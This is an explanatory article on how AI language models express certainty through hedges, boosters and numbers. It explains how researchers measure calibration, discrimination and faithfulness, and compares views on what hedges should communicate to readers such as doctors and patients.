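# How AI systems hedge their claims to know something, and how people read the hedges

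## What a hedge is and how stated certainty is measured

A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the certainty a sentence conveys, such as "I think", "probably" or "it's possible that". People hedge to express doubt, to be polite or to soften a criticism. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned to write from human text and use the same phrases. Researchers study what these phrases correspond to when a program produces them, and how readers interpret them.

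A chatbot asked when Kenya became independent might answer "Kenya became independent in 1964", "I think Kenya became independent in 1964", or "Kenya definitely became independent in 1964". All three answers make the same claim, which is wrong. Kenya became independent in December 1963 and became a republic a year later. A reader in a hurry will probably look up the "I think" version and copy down the "definitely" one. Whether the difference in wording helps that reader depends on what determines it. The wording might reflect how much the model's answers to this question vary, or how often it gets such questions right, or it might be a habit of style.

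"Definitely" is a booster (some papers say "strengthener"), a word that raises the certainty a sentence conveys. Hedges and boosters are called epistemic markers, and an answer with neither is a plain statement. A plain statement still conveys some certainty, usually high. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) therefore treats the absence of a hedge as a marker of its own and analyses it alongside the others.

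A model can also state its certainty as a number, such as "I'm 80% sure". This is called numerical confidence. Researchers usually get these numbers by asking for them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had 30 models rate their own answers from 0 (no belief in the answer) to 10 (full confidence). Ordinary users rarely ask for such ratings, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, so in everyday use people mostly have to judge a model's certainty from its wording.

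### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher asks the same model the Kenya question ten times. It answers 1964 seven times and 1963 three times. A user sees the answer "It's definitely 1964" and, when asked how sure the model seemed, says 95%.

| Quantity | What it describes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | How settled the model is on the answer, estimated from its probabilities or its repeated answers | 70% |
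| Stated confidence | The certainty the output conveys, in words or as a number | "definitely", so close to 100% |
| Perceived confidence | How sure a reader takes the model to be | 95% |
| Correctness | Whether the answer is true | Wrong |

Faithfulness is the match between a model's stated and internal confidence. Saying "definitely" with an internal confidence of 70% is a failure of faithfulness, and a researcher can detect it without knowing any facts about Kenya. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) measured this gap with a score between 0 and 1.

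Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct, so one wrong answer can't show whether a model is calibrated. A researcher might instead collect a hundred answers in which the model wrote "definitely". If only 70 of them are right, the model's "definitely" is badly calibrated. A model can be faithful or calibrated without being both. Had the model answered 1964 ten times out of ten, "definitely" would have been faithful but just as wrong. Had it written "probably 1964", the answer would also have been faithful and wrong, but the error would be little cause for complaint, because a calibrated model should be wrong on three in ten of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

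Ninety-five percent is a fair reading of "definitely", so the error in this example came from the model's choice of word. If the model had written "I think it's 1964" and the user had still taken that to mean 95%, the error would have been the user's. Studies do not always separate these cases. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares the calibration of people's confidence in a model's answers with the calibration of the model's own confidence, and calls the difference the "calibration gap". The gap is a useful measure of the combined error, but it can widen either because the model overstates its certainty or because readers take its words to express more certainty than they do.

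### Estimating internal confidence

A model's confidence has to be estimated, and the most direct estimate uses its token probabilities. An LLM writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every candidate in its vocabulary. This makes confidence simple to estimate on a multiple-choice question. Zhang and colleagues converted the model's scores for the available options into probabilities that add up to 1, and used the probability of the selected option as internal confidence.

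Certainty is harder to measure in free text. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) averages the log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) measures how widely the probability spreads over the candidate tokens at each step. Both measures mix doubt about phrasing with doubt about the fact. If a model gives "1964" a probability of 0.4, "It was 1964" 0.3 and "1963" 0.3, its most likely string has a probability of only 0.4, although the year 1964 has 0.7 in total. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, illustrate the problem with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which a measure over exact strings treats as three different answers.

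In the test cases of *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), the raw entropy of a model's words had a correlation of about zero with uncertainty about the answer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that training on human feedback and the procedure that picks each token often skew the probabilities. Measuring uncertainty this way also requires access to those probabilities, which companies that sell models typically withhold.

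Sampling agreement avoids that last difficulty, at the price of many more calls to the model. The researcher asks the same question again and again and counts the contradictions:

confidence in an answer = 1 − (number of sampled answers that contradict it ÷ number of sampled answers)

Yona and colleagues sampled 20 extra answers per question and used a second model, Google's Gemini Ultra, to judge which ones contradicted the original. For the claim that Barack Obama was born in 1961, a new answer of "August 4, 1961" counts in favour and "Probably 1955" counts against. On 100 examples, the resulting scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels. However, an answer such as "in the 1960s" doesn't contradict the original, so a model that gives vague answers when it is uncertain can still get a high confidence score.

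Semantic entropy starts from the same repeated answers and asks how widely they scatter. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They then computed the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of a group. When the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in the group can be used instead, and this simpler version performed about as well in the paper's tests. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give 3.32. The Kenya answers, split seven to three, give 0.88.

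If the three stray answers had been 1962, 1963 and 1965 instead, sampling agreement would still be 70%, but the entropy would rise to 1.36. Hu and colleagues distinguish confidence, which concerns one specific answer, from uncertainty, which concerns the spread over all possible answers. The grouping step can also fail. When Farquhar's team asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged the model as uncertain.

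None of these numbers is the model's true belief, if it has one. Zhang and colleagues say they treat token probabilities only as one available signal to compare with the words, not as the truth about uncertainty. If a model has learned a common error and repeats it every time, its semantic entropy will be zero. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions produces "I don't know" with low entropy, so this measure does not distinguish an honest refusal from a confidently stated fact. The sampling measures also change with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens, though changing that setting presumably does not change what the model believes.

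### Calibration, discrimination and their scores

If a model attaches 80% to a hundred answers and is calibrated, about eighty of them are right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

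ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% on fifty answers, of which 35 (70%) are right, and 60% on another fifty, of which 30 (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is the simple average of the two gaps, 0.10, where 0 is a perfect score.

A model that writes "60% sure" after every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, because all its answers fall in one bin and the gap in that bin is zero. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use this case in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* to show that calibration guarantees little. Someone reading a single answer can't tell whether it is correct, because every answer has the same label.

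A model that always writes "60% sure" lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. For example, if two right answers have confidence 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 50%, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving every confidence lowers the average from about 68% to 34% but leaves the AUROC at 0.75, because the order of the answers doesn't change. The model that always writes "60% sure" ties every pair and scores 0.5, the same as chance.

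Yona and colleagues surveyed published results on factual questions and found that AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task, and its AUROC averaged 0.79. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a much lower AUROC for semantic entropy, 0.58, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where models tend to repeat the popular error consistently.

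An AUROC in the 0.70s has limited practical use. In a simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting a model's errors from 25% to 5% by withholding its less confident answers meant also withholding 52% of its correct ones.

A method can also have a better ECE but a worse AUROC than another. Tao's team tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions that people had typed into Google Search. When prompted to hedge if uncertain, the model had an ECE of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.60 for its wording. When it gave numerical scores instead, its ECE worsened to 0.32 but its AUROC improved to 0.74. The hedges were closer to the model's actual accuracy on average, but the scores better separated right answers from wrong ones, which makes them more useful to a reader deciding which answers to double-check.

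Refusals complicate such comparisons. Tao and colleagues left them out of the ECE and counted them as zero confidence in the AUROC, so a model that declines questions it would have got wrong can get credit for this only in the AUROC. Long answers are also harder to score, because someone has to break them into separate claims before marking each one right or wrong.

Neither score compares stated confidence with internal confidence. Zhang and colleagues report that comparison separately, using two measures. The first is whether the two kinds of confidence rise and fall together from one question to the next, and the second is whether they are close in value. A model whose stated confidence is always 20 points above its internal confidence would do perfectly on the first measure but poorly on the second.

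### Finding hedges and putting a number on them

All of these scores are calculated from numbers, so anyone scoring hedged prose first has to find the hedges, such as "I think", and assign each one a number for how much certainty it conveys.

The oldest method, and the one that takes the least effort, is to count words from a list. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) has twelve hedges, including "might", "perhaps" and "probably", and seven boosters, including "clearly" and "definitely". It does not include "I think", so the hedged Kenya answer would count as a plain statement. The list in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, does include "I think", along with "approximately", "often" and "generally". That list would count "Nairobi is approximately 480 km from Mombasa by road" as hedged, although "approximately" only limits the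 figure's precision and doesn't express doubt about it. Two studies that use different lists can therefore report different rates of hedging for the same text.

Word lists typically err by missing how words combine. In *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, Chen (2026) applied one to interviews with four public commentators. In the interviews with the investor Ray Dalio, the list flagged 547 sentences as highly certain. A language model given the full sentences classified 223 of them (40.8%) differently, including 135 that it classed as hedged. One of the 135 contains the phrase "never absolutely totally confident", in which the list had counted "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty. Chen treated the model's reading as the better one without a large human check, so the 40.8% disagreement rate is only a rough estimate of the list's error rate, but the individual examples are hard to dispute.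 Two widely used lists from psychology and linguistics produced the same misleading pattern in Chen's data.

A filter for negation helps a little. The one in the moral-judgment study skips a marker if "not", "never" or a similar word is among the three words before it. This filter would discard the false booster in Dalio's phrase but still find no hedge, so the phrase would count as a plain statement.

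Human raters handle such sentences better. Tao's team collected 10,000 expressions of varying certainty from four models and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to score each from 0 to 100, with five scores per expression. Some raters made mistakes of attention, such as giving 100 to outright refusals, which the instructions told them to score as 0. Raters also disagreed in good faith, and the team acknowledges that both 30% and 70% are reasonable scores for "I believe the answer is apple". To clean the data, the team dropped every score more than one standard deviation from the average for its level of confidence, which left 12,762 of 50,000. The remaining scores probably understate how much real readers differ.

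Researchers can also measure how certain a phrase sounds to people by recording how often they rely on an answer that opens with it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on the answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64% of the time with "I believe it's" and 96% of the time with "I am certain it's".

Human ratings are slow to collect, so many recent studies use a second model instead. This works well for finding hedges. Liu and Cohan checked 300 samples by hand and found that their extracting model missed no markers, and that 97% of the markers it reported were in the text. They then average the studied model's internal confidence over the sentences that contain a given marker, which they call marker internal confidence. This measure doesn't depend on what the marker means to people.

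Converting a hedge into a percentage is harder. Yona and colleagues (2024) asked the judging model how probable the claim would seem to someone who had read only the response, and they checked its scores against a public survey of how people read probability phrases. Tao's team objected that the survey covers only 18 phrases. When they tested GPT-5 with Yona's prompt against their own, much larger set of ratings, it was typically off by about 17 points out of 100. A small model that they trained on human ratings was off by about 7, though it had an advantage because its training and test ratings both came from Tao's own survey. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) also got its most accurate assertiveness scores from a model trained on people's ratings.

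When a model judges how certain a speaker is, its characteristic error is to let its own knowledge of the facts affect its answer. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belem, Kelly and colleagues gave models sentences in which a speaker believes it is "likely" or "unlikely" that something is true, and asked how sure the speaker was. The speaker's words were the same whether the statement was true or false, so the models' answers should have been the same too. The six best models scored false statements an average of 7 points lower than true ones, a much larger difference than people showed. For the word "possible", the difference reached 49.5 points. People also disagree about that word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites an older synthesis of 20 studies and 52 expressions, which found broad agreement with the notable exception of "possible".

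This bias can make the model under test appear better at hedging its mistakes than it is. If the right date is 1963, a judge that can identify it may score "It's possibly 1964" as less confident than "It's possibly 1963", although the hedge is identical. Over thousands of answers, that lowers the confidence scores of the wrong ones.

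## The view that hedges should report the model's own uncertainty

Scoring a model's hedges requires deciding what they should report. Yona, Geva and Matias argue that a hedge should report the model's own uncertainty, by which they mean how likely the model is to give conflicting answers to the same question. "I am confident" then means that the model would probably give the same answer if someone asked again.

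In the Kenya example, where the model answered 1964 only seven times in ten, it should therefore write something like "I think it was 1964, but I'm not sure". The reader then knows that the answer is unstable and can look up the date.

The argument concerns factual questions with one clear answer, which models answer from memory without searching the web. A typical example is which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. According to the paper, models have improved on such questions mainly by storing more facts. They have improved much less at distinguishing stored facts from guesses, and Yona and colleagues suspect that there is a limit to how well models can do this.

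### What refusing to answer costs

An obvious way to reduce wrong answers is to have the model refuse whenever its confidence is low. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated the drawbacks of doing this. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, 75% of them right, and drew a confidence score for each. The right answers tended to get higher scores, but the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped, with an AUROC of 0.71. They then rescaled the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining problem had to come from the overlap.

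The simulated model refuses every question on which its confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes correct answers as well as errors. Out of 100 questions, the model starts with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. A threshold high enough to reduce the wrong answers to 5 leaves only 36 right answers, and the model refuses the other 59 questions. It loses 39 correct answers, or 52% of them, to avoid 20 errors.

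The cost falls as discrimination improves:

| AUROC | Share of correct answers discarded | Correct answers left, out of 75 | Correct answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 | about 2 |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 54 | about 1 |
| 0.95 | under 5% | over 71 | under 0.2 |

Published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions, so real models fall around the first two rows. The exact percentages depend on the distributions the team assumed, and a model that made fewer errors to begin with would need to refuse less.

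The table understates the problem because its 5% target counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model refuses. Of the 41 answers the user receives, 5 are wrong, or about 12%. Lowering that share to 5% would require a much higher threshold, which would discard about 97% of the correct answers under the distributions the paper lists for an AUROC of 0.71.

Real models show a similar pattern. Yona and colleagues plotted results from 2025 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most leading models seldom refused to answer and made many errors. The models that made fewer errors refused often and also gave fewer correct answers. No model came close to combining high accuracy with few errors.

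The case for this view would weaken if someone found a better signal of whether a model's answer is true. Some researchers think that models already encode this, and that current methods are too crude to read it. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would let a model refuse to give most of its wrong answers while withholding few correct ones. Yona, Geva and Matias doubt that a single truth signal covers every obscure fact, and they note that such detectors generalise poorly. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to report their own errors. The models learned to report intentional safety violations but not factual mistakes, as one would expect if they had no internal signal for those mistakes. This result is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that no such signal exists.

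### Hedging as the alternative

Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. About 60 are right, but its confidence is the same for all of them, so it can't be used to pick out the correct ones. If the model refuses all 100 questions, the user loses about 60 correct answers. If it answers them all without hedging, the user gets about 40 errors that look like the correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias propose that it give all 100 answers, each with a hedge that reflects its confidence, so that the user keeps the correct ones and knows to be careful.

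They therefore redefine "hallucination", which researchers often use for any false statement of fact by a model, to mean only a confident error. They call an error with an appropriate hedge a hypothesis for the user to consider. They compare the model to a doctor who doesn't know everything but whom patients trust for separating a firm diagnosis from a hunch.

Redefining the word doesn't make any answer more accurate. A hedge that perfectly tracks a confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71 separates right answers from wrong ones no better than the signal does. A reader who ignored every answer below the same threshold would lose the same 39 correct answers. But a hedge, unlike a refusal, lets the reader decide whether to use the answer, and the reader usually has a better idea of how much a mistake would matter and how easy the answer is to check. "I think it was 1964" is good enough for a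 conversation over dinner, and someone ordering a commemorative plaque can look the date up. The advantage of hedging over refusal therefore depends on readers noticing the hedge and acting on it.

Faithful hedging also looks more achievable than perfect accuracy, because it requires a model to match its words to its own internal confidence rather than its answers to the world. All the information for that is already inside the model. If its confidence is 0.6, it has to detect that and choose words that convey it, whether or not 60% of such answers turn out to be true. Yona and colleagues regard faithful hedging as a solvable problem of training and prompting.

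Supporters of this view think a model needs to estimate its own uncertainty even when it can use a search engine. It still has to decide when to search and how far to trust a web page that contradicts its own answer, and both decisions depend on how uncertain it is.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, publish documents on how their models should behave, and both documents ask models to express uncertainty. Anthropic's is closer to the faithful view. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, write that Claude should acknowledge its uncertainty when relevant and avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". They also want that confidence to rest on evidence and sound reasoning, which goes beyond faithfulness, and they consider it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. OpenAI's document, the Model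 Spec, presents hedging more as a way to limit damage. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce harm from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose (OpenAI, 2025). Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of an earlier version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec. Context alone can override a guideline, so a user's evident wish for a blunt answer might be enough to drop the hedge. The latest revision, from August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

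### Scoring faithfulness

To find out how far models are from this ideal, Yona and colleagues (2024) split a response into its separate claims. For each claim they compare internal confidence, taken from sampling agreement, with stated confidence, as scored by the judging model. The score is 1 minus the average gap:

faithfulness = 1 − (sum of |stated confidence − internal confidence| over all claims ÷ number of claims)

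In one of the paper's examples, a response states without hedging that Barack Obama is an American politician, then hedges his birth year, 1961, with "I think" and "I'm not sure". Suppose the response expresses confidence of 1 in the first claim and 0.5 in the second, while the model's internal confidence is 1 and 0.9. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so the response scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

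The model in this example hedged about something it was nearly sure of. Without the hedge, the gaps would have been 0 and 0.1, and the score would have been 0.95. The score falls in the same way when a model flatly states something it is unsure of.

A plain average of these scores over many questions would overrate some models. A model that never hedges would score 0.9 if its internal confidence averaged 0.9, and much less on harder questions, even with the same wording. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by internal confidence, average the scores within each bin, and give every bin equal weight. This approximates the score a model would get if its confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a model that never hedges gets about 0.5.

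In 2024 the team tested five models, three from Google's Gemini family and two from OpenAI, on two sets of questions. One set, PopQA, includes many questions about obscure people and things. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. None of them hedged at all, although even the most confident one averaged only about 0.8 in internal confidence on PopQA.

Asking the models to give vaguer answers when they were unsure made almost no difference, with scores from 0.51 to 0.54. Asking them to hedge when uncertain helped some of them. Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini model, reached 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study. When the team added four worked examples of good hedging to the prompt, Gemini Ultra fell to 0.53, while GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.58 to 0.63. Even in the best cases, the link between stated and internal confidence was weak. The models hedged some answers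 that they gave consistently, and didn't hedge some that varied when the question was repeated.

The scores exclude questions that a model declined to answer, about 1% of the total with the ordinary prompt and 10% with the instruction to hedge, so some of the hardest cases may be missing. All five models are also long out of date, but in May 2026 Yona, Geva and Matias still put current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7.

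### Objections and replies

If a model hedged everything, its hedges would give the reader no information. Yona, Geva and Matias consider such uniform hedging useless and argue that a faithful hedge has to vary with the model's confidence in each answer. In a long response, a hedge could apply to a single date or line of code.

The 2024 score doesn't fully enforce this requirement. Yona, Geva and Matias describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. That is true of a model that never hedges, but one that made every answer sound 50% sure would score 0.75, because its average distance from confidence levels spread evenly between 0 and 1 is only 0.25. It would beat the best result in the 2024 study without showing readers which answers to check. So part of the improvement to 0.70 may have come simply from hedging more. A rank correlation would detect this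 uniform hedging, because it measures whether stated confidence rises when internal confidence does. *MetaFaith* (2025), a follow-up study, reports one alongside the binned score.

Another objection is that agreement among repeated answers can be misleading. A model may have absorbed a popular misconception, or its later training may have narrowed its output to one answer. Answers can also disagree because a question is ambiguous and the model has correctly answered two readings of it, which is why Yona and colleagues (2024) excluded ambiguous questions from their tests. Ordinary users often ask such questions, and the helpful hedge is then "it depends which one you mean", not "I'm not sure". Yona, Geva and Matias accept that one confidence figure can't capture this, and that a model would need to identify where its uncertainty comes from. The definition of faithfulness doesn't depend on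 repeated answers, though. The 2024 paper allows other estimates of a model's internal confidence, such as ones based on its internal representations, although these would need their own defence.

A model might also learn to hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure name, without drawing on its own uncertainty. Because models tend to be less consistent about obscure names, this would probably improve its faithfulness score. But it would hedge about obscure facts it had learned well and hedge too little about familiar topics it had learned poorly. A score that only compares the model's words with its confidence can miss this. Yona, Geva and Matias call for experiments on what causes the hedges and point to work on introspection in which researchers insert a concept into a model's internal activity to see whether the model reports it.

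The most serious difficulty is that a faithful model can state something false without hedging, as it would if it answered 1964 every time. Yona, Geva and Matias call such cases "honest mistakes" and say that only better knowledge will remove them. They therefore want developers to pursue faithful hedging alongside factual accuracy.

That reply leaves a gap in the argument for hedging over refusal. In the example of 100 answers with 60% confidence, 60 were right only because the model's internal confidence was well calibrated, which faithfulness doesn't guarantee. The paper cites evidence that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes internal confidence less well calibrated and usually too high. A model that faithfully reported this inflated confidence would pass the error on to its readers. Yona and colleagues list preserving the original signal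 as an open problem. Even a perfectly faithful "I am confident" describes how consistently the model answers, and a reader who wants to know when Kenya became independent may well take it as a claim about the date.

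## The views that start from the reader and from the situation

Two other views of hedging start from how a hedge affects its readers. According to the first, a hedge means whatever its reader takes it to mean, so a model should choose words that leave the reader with the right belief or the right degree of caution. According to the second, hedging is a social act whose proper form depends on who is speaking, to whom, and about what.

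### Calibrating the reader's forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if people can make calibrated forecasts from its text. In their main example, a doctor asks a model for a clinical note and later has to decide what condition the patient has. After reading the note, the doctor might put 20% on condition A and 80% on condition B. The test applies to these numbers in the doctor's head:

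P(an answer is right, given that the reader assigns it probability p) = p

The strictest version requires the reader's whole forecast to be calibrated, including the probabilities of the less likely answers. A weaker version covers only the answer the reader thinks most likely. Both work for a long text with twenty claims and mixed hedges, because the reader's forecast on each question gives a number to score.

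Suppose a model writes "The patient probably has condition A, otherwise B" in 100 notes, and A turns out to be right in 70 of them. Two doctors read the same notes, and one takes "probably" to mean 70% while the other takes it to mean 90%. The model is calibrated for the first doctor and overconfident for the second.

The difference affects their decisions. Say that treating for A at once does 10 units of harm if the patient has B and none otherwise, while waiting for a test always does 2 units. The first doctor expects immediate treatment to do 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of harm, and waits. The second expects 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit, and treats. Over 100 patients, the second doctor's choice does 300 units of harm, when the doctor expected 100 and waiting would have done 200. Band and colleagues build on an earlier proof that calibrated forecasts let people estimate correctly how much harm each way of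 deciding will do.

Readers weigh the possible losses only after they make a forecast. If waiting meant a loss of 5 units, the first doctor would treat at once, with the same belief of 70%. Linguistic calibration therefore depends on how readers interpret the model's text, but not on what is at stake for them.

To train a model towards this goal, Band's team rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer. When A is right 70% of the time, the average reward is −0.61 if the reader forecasts 70% and −0.76 if the reader forecasts 90%. The reward also favours discrimination. If half of the notes are right 90% of the time and the other half 50%, the average reward is −0.51 if the reader can tell them apart from the wording, compared with −0.61 if the reader puts 70% on all of them.

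The team applied this to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, using a simulated reader in place of people during training. When real people made forecasts from the model's texts, the forecasts were much better calibrated than those made from the texts of a version trained only to be accurate, and they were right at least as often. The test was easier than real use, though, because the researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, which a real doctor would not do. Many of the model's confidence statements were also percentages, which are hard to misread, so the result is weaker evidence about phrases like "fairly sure".

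Readers of the same text may also disagree about what a phrase means. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers for the range of confidence that a phrase conveys. Some of the ranges for the same phrase didn't overlap, so no choice of words can be calibrated for both of those readers. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* also objects that hedged answers are often hard to use in later tasks. It proposes instead to treat a hedge as a set of possible answers and trade precision for accuracy, so an unsure model might say that Kenya became independent "in the early 1960s".

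### Measuring what people do with an answer

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) argue in *REL-A.I* that even well-calibrated wording can lead to risky behaviour, so researchers should measure reliance directly. They do this with a trivia game in which players see a question and the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", but not the answer. Players can either rely on the AI and win or lose points, or say they will look up the answer later and score nothing.

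In one version of the game, people relied on moderately confident phrases about five percentage points more when the AI otherwise sounded unsure than when it otherwise sounded certain. So people could rely on two models to different degrees even if both used "I'm pretty sure" for equally accurate answers. A score based on the words alone would rate the two models the same. Band's definition doesn't fully capture the effect either, because it assumes a reader who makes a forecast from the question and the text, with no memory of earlier answers.

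However, a reliance rate doesn't show how often people should rely on the answers. If a correct answer wins one point and a wrong one loses one, a sensible player relies on every answer with a 70% chance of being right, not on 70% of them. If a wrong answer loses ten points, the same player should rely on an answer only when its chance of being right is above about 91%. A researcher who calls a phrase safe therefore has to say how bad a mistake would be.

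### Hedging as a social act

According to Terranova and colleagues' summary of early linguistic work on hedges, George Lakoff (1973) challenged the idea that every sentence is simply true or false. He argued that many categories have vague edges, and that hedges make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. Someone who calls a penguin "sort of a bird" doubts only how well the word "bird" fits. Bruce Fraser (2010) focused more on the speaker. For him, a hedge shows how committed the speaker is to a statement, and using hedges well is a basic part of knowing how to talk to people.

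How firmly people state a claim depends on more than their evidence for it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) collects research on why people hedge. A teacher who writes "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" may be certain that the student did. People hedge more when they address a boss or a parent, and when the consequences are serious. They also hedge to protect themselves. Confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while speakers who hedged keep more of their listeners' trust after an error.

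Doctors do this too. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared the notes that clinicians signed with the drafts written by software that listens to consultations. When clinicians replaced a passage, they added hedges more often than they removed them. The paper describes hedging as a way to manage risk as well as to express doubt, and we can't tell from the edits alone which motive the clinicians had.

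Listeners consider why a speaker might hedge. In one of the experiments that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, though the two conditions were equally common. The original study's explanation was that people expect others to break bad news gently, so they hear the word as tact.

Ulmer's team argue that models should follow more of these human practices, a principle they call anthropomimetic (human-imitating) uncertainty. They reason that people will read a chatbot's hedges as they read a person's anyway, so the hedges should work similarly. They don't want models to seem more human.

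Current models adapt their hedging to the social situation, but not in a way that keeps it in line with their accuracy. The team put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and changed only the roles, for example to an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. In the neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. In strict hierarchies they nearly always expressed it, often in both forms. The match between their stated confidence and their accuracy also varied drastically between roles. A human employee might also hedge more in front of the boss, but colleagues who know the employee can allow for it.

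That ability to make allowances depends on consistency. People differ in what they mean by "probably", but each person tends to use the word consistently, so a listener can learn what that person means by it. Ulmer and colleagues want models to be consistent too, to adapt to a user's knowledge and tolerance for risk, and to explain where a doubt comes from. If a model says "I'm not sure, because the scan is blurred" rather than just "I'm not sure", a doctor knows to order another scan. They admit that such explanations will be hard to get right, since researchers still struggle to explain a model's ordinary answers and have no agreed way to measure its uncertainty.

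### The same 70%, told to a doctor and to an anxious patient

Suppose a model has analysed a scan and puts the chance that a lump is benign at 70%. To keep the case simple, assume that this is both its internal confidence and the share of such cases it gets right. The doctor asks what it found, and so does the patient, who is frightened. Each view would allow wording along these lines:

| Aim of the hedge | To the doctor | To the patient |
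|---|---|---|
| Report the model's own state | "Probably benign, about 70%" | "Probably benign, about 70%" |
| Give the reader the right belief | "Probably benign" | "Of ten lumps that look like this, about seven are benign" |
| Fit the situation | "About 70% benign. One margin is unclear, so a biopsy is needed" | "It's more likely to be harmless than not, about seven in ten. The scan is blurred at one edge, and a biopsy will settle it" |

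For Yona and colleagues, a faithful hedge depends only on the model's internal state. The patient's fear doesn't alter that state, so the model should convey the same certainty to both. It could use simpler vocabulary for the patient, as long as the words still expressed 70%. But the certainty that words express depends on how readers understand them. Even the 2024 faithfulness score depends on how certain a response would sound, so this view also assumes a reader, though an average one. A hedge can therefore be faithful and still misinform a patient who understands "probably" in an unusual way.

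On Band's definition, the doctor and the patient should both come away believing the probability is 70%. The words should differ only if the two read them differently, and they may read "probably" the same way. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) cites an earlier synthesis in which people on average took "probable" to mean 70% and "likely" 72%. "Common" would be a bad word to use for both readers, because European guidance on drug labels uses it for side effects that occur in 1% to 10% of patients, while the average person takes it to mean 59%. A model's own usage isn't a reliable guide to how people read these words, either. According to USC Information Sciences Institute's *When Probably Isn't Enough*, people may read "likely" as about two-thirds, but GPT-4 often put it closer to four-fifths.

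Adding a number is the obvious safeguard for the patient. In the University of Oregon's *When doctors skip the numbers, patients may misjudge health risks*, the researcher Peters explains that people understand risks better when a number accompanies the word. Ulmer and colleagues point out that numbers can also mislead. Some people find them difficult, and "72%" suggests a precision that the model may not have, whereas most listeners understand "70%" as approximate.

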